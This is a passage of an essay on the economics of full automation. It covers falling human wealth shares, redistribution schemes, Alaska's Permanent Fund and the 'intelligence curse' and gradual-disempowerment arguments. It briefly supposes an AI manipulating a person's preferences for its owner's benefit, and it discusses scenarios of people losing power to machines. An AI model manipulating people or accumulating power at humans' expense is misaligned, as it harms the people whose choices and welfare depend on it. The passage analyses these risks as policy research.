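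The rate of return equals the growth rate when an economy reinvests nearly everything, as in von Neumann's model. If people consume 3% of their wealth, the economy can reinvest that much only if other owners, which could be AI systems, hold most of the wealth and consume a smaller share of it. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which autonomous AI systems own some of the equipment, respect human property and build up wealth alongside people. The human share of such an economy tends towards zero.

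While people still own most of the wealth, their consumption keeps the whole economy growing more slowly than r, so their share falls more slowly too. If the other owners consume nothing, the ratio of people's wealth to those owners' wealth halves every 23 years. If people started with 90% of all wealth, their share would take 73 years to fall to 50% and another 73 to fall to 10%.

The same formula applies to any group of owners. A family with modest savings usually consumes a larger fraction of its wealth than a billionaire does, so its share falls even if both earn the same return. The family may also earn a lower return, for example if it keeps its money in a bank while a few private investors own the fastest-growing companies. The next table shows how much the return matters when people consume 3% of their wealth.

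| People's return (r) | Growth of total wealth (g) | People's share | Growth of people's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | stays the same | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | halves every 23 years | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | halves every 23 years | 27% |
| 5% | 30% | halves every 2.5 years | 2% |
| 2% | 30% | halves every 2.2 years | −1% |

### When a smaller share leaves people poorer

A falling share doesn't have to make anyone poorer. If returns and growth are both 30%, total wealth grows about 1,000-fold in the 23 years it takes people's share to halve, so they end up with about 500 times the wealth they started with.

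It is less certain that they can buy 500 times as much food. Suppose the islanders together own a tenth of the island's 5 million units of equipment, earn 10% a year on it, and consume only their upkeep, 15,000 units a year in total. The whole economy also grows by 10% a year. If upkeep stays the same, it takes up a smaller fraction of their wealth every year, so their share of the economy falls from 10% but levels off at 7%. If upkeep rises as fast as total wealth, their share falls by 0.3 percentage points every year, and after 33 years they have nothing left.

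Pueyo's worry about rising food prices, in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, is therefore the one to take seriously. People who own land or other scarce assets have some protection against it. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), who benefits from automation depends on income, on who owns such assets, and on whether the same people have both. That conclusion comes from a theoretical model, and all the paper's numbers are simulated. But the basic point is easy to see on the island, where owning a potato field would protect an islander just as reserving land for them would.

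A falling share could also hurt people if political power depends on relative wealth. People who owned a thousandth of a huge economy might eat very well, but they would have few votes as shareholders. If political influence worked the same way, the owners of the rest could change the laws that protect people's property.

### Sharing wealth without producing less

If a state ordered farmers to sell food cheaply to help the islanders, the farmers might grow less of it. The second welfare theorem, a basic result in economics, gives a reason to redistribute wealth instead of controlling prices.

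An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the theorem, a market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation if the state first redistributes what people own. The state can therefore decide how to share wealth separately from how to produce it. For example, it could give each islander machines worth 500 units, which yield 50 units a year, and let everyone trade, without needing to know who likes potatoes or which robots should dig them.

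The theorem assumes convexity, which means that people prefer a mixture of goods to an extreme and that producers don't keep becoming more efficient as they grow. The transfers must also be ones that people can't change by behaving differently. A tax on profits doesn't meet this condition, because an owner can avoid some of it by investing less. Full automation would remove one common objection to redistribution, that taxes on wages discourage work, because nobody would need that work. But taxes on machines could still discourage people from building them.

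Efficiency alone doesn't guarantee that people survive. If one owner had everything and cared about nobody else, letting the other 999 islanders starve could be Pareto-efficient, because feeding them would leave the owner with less.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that superintelligent AI could break the theorem's conditions, so that redistribution and efficiency would no longer be separable. Perrier lists seven conditions:

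- The set of possible outcomes must be convex, or close enough for the proof to work.
- Institutions must have a settled rule about whose welfare counts.
- They must protect any rights that no payment could replace.
- If an AI's preferences change with the situation, there must be a stable way to decide which ones count.
- Nobody may manipulate other people's preferences between the transfer and the trade.
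- Rules must cover AI systems that copy or rewrite themselves.
- Institutions must be able to check that they got the outcome they intended.

Suppose the state gives an islander shares on Monday, and the market opens on Friday. On Wednesday, an AI persuades the islander to want only a product that the AI's owner sells. The state chose its transfers to suit Monday's preferences, so Friday's trades produce a different outcome from the one it planned. Manipulation is harder to deal with than pollution because it changes the preferences by which the damage would be measured, whereas breathing smoke leaves them stable.

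Perrier grants that these conditions are necessary only for the standard proof, so a state might find another way to reach a good allocation. Some of the conditions matter mainly if the welfare of AI systems counts. If institutions decided that it doesn't, they would have less reason to worry about how many copies an AI makes of itself or which of its preferences are real. They would still have to prevent manipulation and check results, since both affect human owners.

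Real economies have never fully met the theorem's conditions, and states redistribute wealth anyway. The argument seems to me more useful as a guide to designing transfers. For example, if clever machines can talk people out of their shares, the state has a reason to give people shares they can't sell.

### Ways to give people a claim on machine output

A state can choose from several arrangements, or combine them:

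| Arrangement | Who is covered | Effect on growth | How it can run down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately held shares | Owners and their heirs | Small, if owners consume little | Owners sell their shares, consume too much or earn low returns |
| Public wealth fund | Every resident, if it pays a dividend | Depends on how the state gets the assets | The state withdraws more than the fund earns |
| Public ownership of compute | Every resident, if the state passes on the income | Slower if the state spends what private owners would reinvest | Chips wear out, or stop being the scarce resource |
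| Tax on capital | Whoever the state pays | Slower, as owners have less to reinvest | Owners move or hide their capital |
| Tax on land | Whoever the state pays | Little | The state undervalues or exempts land |
| Universal payment | Everyone | Depends on how the state pays for it | The payment lags behind prices |

Private shares work well for people who have them, but most people have few. Growiec and colleagues discuss universal basic capital, which would give everyone a right to part of the income from capital. In one proposal they cite, large companies would transfer some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Payments would then rise automatically as the stock of capital grew. Growiec and colleagues stress that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate these rights, because otherwise the rights would soon become as concentrated as ordinary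 shares.

Owners can also live abroad, where a government may find it harder to tax them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines a case in which AI companies use their pricing power to take a quarter of a country's output as rent, meaning income beyond what they need to stay in business. If the government doesn't tax this rent, foreigners end up owning about 80% of the country's capital. A levy on digital services and a withholding tax on payments sent abroad together reduce that share to a little over 40%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they illustrate the paper's advice to watch ownership as well as tax revenue, since a government could collect plenty of tax for years while its citizens' share of the capital shrank.

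### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaska voters created a public wealth fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, in 1976 to save part of the state's oil royalties. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC) manages it. According to APFC's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, the state constitution protects the fund's principal, but legislators can spend its realised earnings by a simple majority vote. A law limits annual withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. These withdrawals provide more than 66% of the state's general fund revenue.

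Alaska's fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, after earning 12.42% over the year and paying out $3.8 billion (APFC, 2026). That is about $150,000 for each of the roughly 600,000 residents who receive its dividend. Even if the state spent none of it on services, a 5% withdrawal would give each of them about $7,500, which is not enough to live on in Alaska. Norway's fund is much larger, at about $2.35 trillion, or over $400,000 per Norwegian, according to *Fondi më i madh sovran i pasurisë në botë* (TV-SHENJA, 2026).

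Alaska's Permanent Fund has to earn 7.6% a year to pay out 5% and keep up with inflation. *Growing the Permanent Fund is good, but it forces decisions* (Persily, 2026) reports that the fund lost money in two of the past ten years and earned less than 7.6% in three others. Over 35 years, however, the fund has kept pace with its target of 5% plus inflation, according to the state's investment consultants, quoted in KTOO's *Alaska Permanent Fund's performance compares favorably to peers, evaluators tell lawmakers* (2026).

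However, a fund that only just meets this target stays the same size in real terms, apart from new royalties, so its share of a growing economy falls. If AI raised both the fund's returns and economic growth to 30% a year, the fund could still pay out 5% and grow by 25% a year, but its share of the economy would halve every 14 years.

Legislators can also weaken the fund without selling anything. In the 2026 fiscal year, they did not make the transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected the principal from inflation, so the money stayed where a simple majority could spend it. Persily describes a bill that would strengthen the fund by cutting the maximum withdrawal to 4.5%. The state would have less to spend for several years but could withdraw more later.

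The dividend has lost value even though the fund is in good shape. *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that residents are due to receive $1,200 in October 2026. This consists of a $1,000 dividend and $200 of extra oil revenue. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or about $3,300 in today's money, according to the Juneau Empire. A formula still in state law would have paid roughly $3,800 this year, the Miami Herald reports. But the state stopped using the formula in 2016, and the Alaska Supreme Court then ruled that the payouts were not mandatory, according to the Juneau Independent.

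Imas favours a fund of this kind because it gives people a stake in capital without discouraging investment, whereas a tax on AI companies might discourage it. The fund avoids discouraging investment if the state buys its shares at market prices with money it already has, such as oil royalties. If the state instead made companies hand over a fifth of their shares for nothing, investors would lose a fifth of their future profits, much as they would under a 20% profit tax.

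### Owning or rationing compute

A state could also give citizens part of the income that goes to compute in Restrepo's model by owning data centres and renting them out. It would have to set some of the rent aside to replace old chips. If chips lasted five years and the state spent all the rent, it would have nothing left to rent out after five years. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* finds that compute earns a lasting rent only while computing capacity limits production. If electricity became the limit, the income would shift to the owners of power stations, and a state that owned only data centres would lose it.

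The state could sell permits to build chips and robots instead of owning them. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues (2026) to cap production of both, auction tradable permits to companies, and pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend" from the proceeds. Permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because owners would have to pay before building anything. The cap would slow growth, which is partly why Larsen and colleagues want it.

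### Taxes on capital, land and consumption

A tax on capital can keep people from falling behind other owners, even if people consume all the revenue. Suppose that other owners reinvest everything and pay a tax at the rate τ on their returns, while people's own returns are tax-free. The other owners' wealth grows at (1 − τ)r and people's wealth grows at r − m, so people keep pace if

τ = m / r

If people consume 3% of their wealth and returns are 30%, a 10% tax is enough. If returns are only 10%, the state needs a 30% tax.

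The tax slows growth because people consume what the owners would have reinvested. On the island, a 3% tax on the machines' output would cover everyone's upkeep at first and reduce growth from 10% to 9.7% a year. After 50 years, the economy would be about 13% smaller than without the tax, but both the economy and the tax revenue would still have grown about 100-fold.

A state could therefore cut the tax rate over time if it only wanted to keep people at their old standard of living. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds something similar in a model where AI replaces some workers and raises the pay of others. To keep the displaced workers' consumption at its old level, the state has to tax the workers who gain. The rate rises at first, as the displaced workers' wages fall, and later comes down because a smaller fraction of much higher incomes is enough. If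 the state instead wants everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. AI can't replace everyone in this model, so its results apply only to the years before full automation.

They also consider what happens if a single company controls AI. Taxing only its profits wouldn't raise enough to compensate the displaced workers at first, because the profits grow more slowly than the workers' losses. As AI improves, the profits overtake the losses, and the tax raises enough to compensate them.

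Owners can move capital abroad to avoid tax, so Growiec and colleagues think capital taxes would often need international agreement. Land can't move, and taxing it does little to discourage production because nobody produces land. They cite an objection by Trammell and Patel that less than 5% of income comes from natural resources, a share that has been fairly flat and may take a long time to rise much. A land tax couldn't replace most people's wages today, but it could still be useful insurance because its revenue would rise if demand from robots pushed up the price of land and food.

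A tax on consumption doesn't discourage investment, and Growiec and colleagues report research suggesting that it could raise much of the revenue needed while wages are falling. It works less well if AI systems or rich owners use most of what the economy produces to build more machines. An owner who behaved like our planner would pay no consumption tax, because they would consume nothing.

### What still works after full automation

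Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model where production needs both hardware, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Before full automation, some essential thinking still needs people, so human work stays scarce and valuable. Afterwards, AI can do all of it, and copies of the software can run on whatever hardware is available. Hardware becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software fall towards zero.

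They then ask how each policy would affect inequality in what people own and in what they can spend. For the taxes and permits, they assume the state divides the revenue equally among everyone.

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | lower | lower |
| Tax on capital or compute | unchanged | lower |
| Compute and robot permits | unchanged | lower |
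| Tax on energy or land | unchanged | lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Tax on consumption | unchanged | lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Tax on AI software | unchanged | unchanged |

The last row includes "token taxes", which are taxes on the use of AI models. Growiec and colleagues find that such a tax could reduce inequality in the short run but would become irrelevant as software's share of income shrinks. This finding depends on their assumption that each input earns roughly what it contributes to production. If a few companies kept a monopoly on the best models, they might still charge high prices for software, and a token tax could raise money for longer.

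Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a universal basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income, both of which would give people a share of what the hardware earns. They suspect that the basic income would be harder to maintain, because owners would still hold the capital and could hide it, move it abroad or lobby for the payment to rise more slowly than their profits. Basic capital would also need protection, because its value to holders depends on their shares continuing to pay out.

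No country has introduced a permanent universal basic income, so there is little direct evidence on whether one would last. In experiments, such payments have generally improved people's well-being and only slightly reduced how much they work. After full automation, any effect on work would matter much less than whether the payment kept up with the price of food.

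## Keeping support in place when people are not needed

A constitution can promise every islander food, and a register can list every islander as a shareholder, but neither is worth much unless somebody enforces it. Suppose the island's state taxes the machines' output at 3% and divides the money among the 1,000 islanders. At first, islanders also collect the tax, judge disputes, guard the warehouses and repair the power lines, so owners who refused to pay would soon be in trouble. Twenty years later, robots do all of this, and a few owners control the robots. What would make those owners go on paying? (The island calculations in this section are again illustrations.)

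*The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The essay describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the machines. They could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Going on strike would give everyone else no leverage, because nobody would want their work, and robot soldiers would not change sides out of sympathy. A basic income funded by a tax on capital would then depend on the owners' goodwill.

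### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same reasoning to governments and companies. Their argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening to revolt.
2. Governments therefore pay for schools, roads and courts, which make people more productive, and companies offer good pay to attract skilled workers.
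3. When machines do the work better and more cheaply, the money comes from AI and from the companies that make or use it.
4. Spending on people then brings no return, so governments and companies cut it.
5. People without an income find it hard to demand anything, and AI helps governments to spot a revolt early and put it down.

Drago and Laine give teachers as one example. Parents may still want human teachers after AGI, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply a similar share elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse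 had begun.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because a government that no longer profits from healthy workers may have other reasons to pay for hospitals. Governments already spend a great deal on retired people, most of whom will never repay it in taxes, because retired people vote and their families care about them. If this continued after AGI, people could keep government support even when they were no longer profitable. So the argument depends mainly on the last step, in which people lose the power to remove or threaten those who govern them.

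### Countries that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens' work. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a government funded mainly by AI to have incentives similar to those of a rentier state.

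Drago and Laine begin with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This isn't a very clear example, because untapped minerals earn a government nothing. In the passage they quote, the World Bank also blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule, any of which can keep a country poor.

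Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Drago and Laine also quote, is more useful. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had incomes from natural resources slightly above $8,000 per person. Each country's autocrat had ruled since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. Oman's public services expanded quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, most people stayed very poor, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

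Resource income alone therefore doesn't determine how a ruler treats people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and that those who face a credible threat of revolt provide welfare to win support. If they are right, that is bad for the islanders, because Oman's hospitals depended on a threat that robot police could remove. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths.

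Norway avoided the curse in a more encouraging way. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whose study Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway.

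Some political scientists doubt that oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, instead of comparing oil states with other states, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and begun to collect most of the income. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A government that owned the machines might need its citizens less than one that had to tax many private owners.

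This research better supports the claim that good institutions should exist before the money arrives than the claim that the money ruins every country that gets it. But oil may be too mild a comparison for AI. Oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, and they must plan for when the oil runs out or loses its value. Drago and Laine point out that AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and that it won't run out.

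### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen as companies, governments and individuals each find it convenient to rely on machines.

People influence governments deliberately by voting, and companies by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and companies can't function without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. We rarely notice this influence because no society has ever been without it.

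Governments depend on people in three main ways. First, a government that lives on taxes from its citizens' earnings wants them to earn more. Second, it relies on police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd and may let someone else overthrow a government that treats their families badly. Third, it relies on human officials and judges, who interpret the law with some discretion. AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence. If AI also drafted the laws and decided the cases, people might need an AI even to find out what their rights were.

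Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In one, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the other, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford food. The first could lead to the second, since people who had lost their influence could not stop prices rising or payments shrinking.

An unhealthy part of society can influence the parts that might correct it. Voters could make the state tax the owners of machines, but the owners could also use their profits to influence voters and the state, as tobacco companies did for decades with public opinion and governments. Relying on the state would also make people more dependent on it. If the island's state replaced lost wages with a payment, the islanders would eat, but they would depend on the state's money, and the state would no longer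 depend on their taxes.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, finds the economic part unconvincing. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it at more than 50%. The author therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, and finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies could lose it. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers what was happening, and are few enough to reach an agreement. The argument assumes that AI does what its developers intend, and on that assumption the author guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power.

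This is a good reply to the claim that all people would lose control, but it doesn't help people who own nothing, because an islander whose payments stop goes hungry whether a machine or a rich neighbour ended them.

Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political movements and open conflict. He adds that people act on what they expect, just as depositors who believe a bank will fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money. Major upheaval could therefore come before the technology does.

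Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But resistance can fail, or bring a worse government to power, and it has the best chance while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers. It helps if the fear of losing their jobs leads people to organise early, because they may have little to bargain with once the jobs have gone. The critical notes argue that a gradual change leaves time to respond to problems as they appear, but the extra time helps only if people can still respond by the time they see the problems.

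*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates depending on machines from losing power to them. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or dismiss whoever they delegated to. They lose their power permanently only if they have no realistic way to get it back. For the islanders, that depends on whether they could restore the payments if somebody stopped making them.

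### Power that people already have

People have a good deal of power now and could use it to bind whoever comes later. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company, the A-corp, through which the law could hold AI agents liable. It grants that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, and suggests taxing these companies and redistributing the money, especially to people who lose their jobs. For other threats to human influence, it relies on politics, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

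People can vote without a job, so they would keep this power if they lost their wages, but it might stop having much effect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes politicians who attend to visible but minor issues and leave the important ones to machines. Each time the machines bypass people, people lose some of the expertise and standing they need to object. They end up with voting rights and formal authority but no real power. Something like this happened to the British monarchy. Ministers still govern in the king's name, as they did not when monarchs ruled directly, though the monarchy lost its power partly through civil war and revolution, which nobody could have missed at the time.

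Courts can protect people who have very little power. Germany's constitutional court sided with asylum seekers against the government over their benefits, even though they had no vote and their claims were politically unpopular. But the ruling worked because human officials obeyed it. If machines administered the benefits, both the court and the voters would need a way to make the machines obey.

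Rich owners also have a reason to defend the law, because if they ask the state to cancel other people's shares, it might cancel theirs next. This gives unsellable shares some protection that a yearly payment lacks, since a government can cut a payment without threatening anyone's property. That protection is far from guaranteed, because governments have often taken property from one group while leaving others alone. Losing the shares would also be more serious than it is today, because people could no longer fall back on wages.

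*The benevolence of the butcher* argues that owning shares secures nothing unless people also control the machines. Each person could hold part of a cryptographic key, so that the machines would carry out an order only if enough people approved it. The system would have to let large groups block an order without letting any one person bring the country to a halt. The essay does not solve this problem, and it expresses doubt that such a system could work across borders.

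Kulveit and colleagues suggest milder measures, including human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI may own, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly temporary, because companies gain more by evading them as AI improves, and admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful by building AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and putting it in ordinary people's hands. That could gain valuable time, but it wouldn't solve the island's problem, which begins once machines can do everything more cheaply.

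Any arrangement also has to last a long time. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody repeals the islanders' payments, the payments have a 60% chance of lasting 50 years and a 37% chance of lasting 100. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, they have a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. Voters today can reverse a repeal by electing a different government, but if they had lost that ability, a single repeal would end the payments permanently.

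### How much the owners would gain by stopping

At 10% growth and with constant upkeep, supporting all the islanders forever takes 3.3% of the island's initial wealth. It would take about 0.5% of the island's wealth after 20 years of growth and only 0.03% after 50, so the longer the owners keep paying, the less they gain by stopping, relative to their wealth.

This counts against the intelligence curse argument. Its fourth step assumes that owners and governments cut whatever brings no return, but people often keep paying small expenses out of decency, habit or concern for their reputation. Owners who cared only slightly about the islanders might still pay 0.03%, as with Christiano's faint concern, and only owners like the strict planner would be sure to stop.

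The riskiest time may therefore come early, when human work has lost most of its value but feeding everyone still takes a noticeable share of wealth. If upkeep or payments rise as fast as wealth, the danger doesn't pass, because ending them always saves the owners the same share.

### Would societies that support people fall behind?

Even generous owners might stop paying to support people if they feared a rival who paid nothing. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that competition with other states limits which institutions a state can choose. For example, bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small elites of charioteers ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Robot armies might reverse that change. Drago and Laine also warn that a state which taxed AI companies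 to pay a basic income could fall behind the others.

Whether the island would fall far behind depends on the kind of support. Suppose a rival island has the same land and machines but no people to feed, and both islands' machines grow by 10% a year. The table shows the first island's wealth as a percentage of its rival's under three policies. Under the first, support is a fixed amount, equal to 0.3% of wealth at the start. Under the other two, it is a constant share of wealth.

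| Years | Fixed ration, 0.3% of wealth in the first year | 0.3% of wealth every year | 3% of wealth every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| 50 | 96.7% | 86.1% | 21.8% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 74.0% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 54.8% | 0.2% |

With a fixed ration, the first island ends up 3.3% behind its rival, which is about 18 weeks of growth. Real countries compete for centuries despite much larger gaps. Giving people a constant share of wealth instead lowers the growth rate, so the gap widens for as long as growth continues. If the island gave its people 3% of its wealth each year, they would live in luxury, but after a century the rival would be 21 times as rich and might be able to take whatever it wanted.

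A useful policy between these two is to let support grow more slowly than wealth, which limits the gap. If the islanders' ration rose by 5% a year, it would be more than ten times as large after 50 years, yet the island would never fall more than 6.6% behind. The island could also give the islanders a constant share and cut back if a rival became threatening, though owners would then have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

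But if competition for scarce land made upkeep rise as fast as wealth, even a fixed ration would take a constant share, and the gap between the islands would widen. Eventually, a shortage of land would stop growth on both. The economy of the island that supports people would then be about 3% smaller than its rival's, since people use the equivalent of 300 of its 10,000 hectares. This assumes that the rival hadn't conquered it by then.

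A lead as small as 18 weeks could still be decisive in some contests, such as a race to build a weapon that would let the first island disarm the other. The islands would then have a reason to agree that both will support people. According to the critical notes on *Gradual Disempowerment*, such agreements are feasible because only a few states lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for cheating.

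*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more pessimistic. In one of its scenarios, countries agree to limit automation, but the agreement fails because any country that cheats gains so much. This is plausible because such a limit can lower growth for as long as it lasts. The same failure is less plausible for an agreement to feed people, since a country that broke it would gain only a few per cent. Competition is therefore a much weaker argument against giving people enough to live on than against keeping them in jobs that machines do better.

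### A checklist for judging an arrangement

Anyone judging a promise to support people could start with four questions.

- **Who can repeal it?** The more people who have to agree, the safer it is. Those who control the machines count even if the law gives them no say, because they may be able to ignore the law.
- **What would they gain?** A fixed ration becomes less tempting to repeal as the economy grows, while a constant share does not.
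- **Who could stop them?** Voters, judges and shareholders count only if they could still act when machines do the work of officials, police and soldiers.
- **Does it have to be in force before human work loses its value?** It does if people would need to strike, or withhold taxes or military service, to obtain it.

The table applies these questions to some of the arrangements discussed so far.

| Arrangement | Who can repeal it | What they gain | Who could stop them | Needed beforehand? |
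|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Legislators, by a simple majority | Money for other spending | Voters | It exists, but needs stronger protection |
| Germany's guaranteed minimum | Legislators can set the amount but not drop the guarantee by ordinary law | Lower spending | The constitutional court, if officials or machines obey it | Yes, including control over the machines that pay it |
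| Shares that nobody can sell | Whoever can change property law | The income from the shares | Courts, and owners who fear for their own property | Yes, while voters can still demand them |
| Tax on the use of AI models | Legislators | Support from AI companies | Voters | Yes |
| Shared key to the machines | Whoever can build machines without the lock | Full control | Keyholders, if they control enough machines | Yes, before anyone has machines outside the system |

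*Position* argues that governments should pass its proposed tax on AI use now, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense even if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, this tax becomes irrelevant after full automation. The law should therefore guarantee what people receive and let the state change what it taxes to fund it. Payments should also start immediately, because a promise to start them after AGI would leave the decision to whoever held power then.
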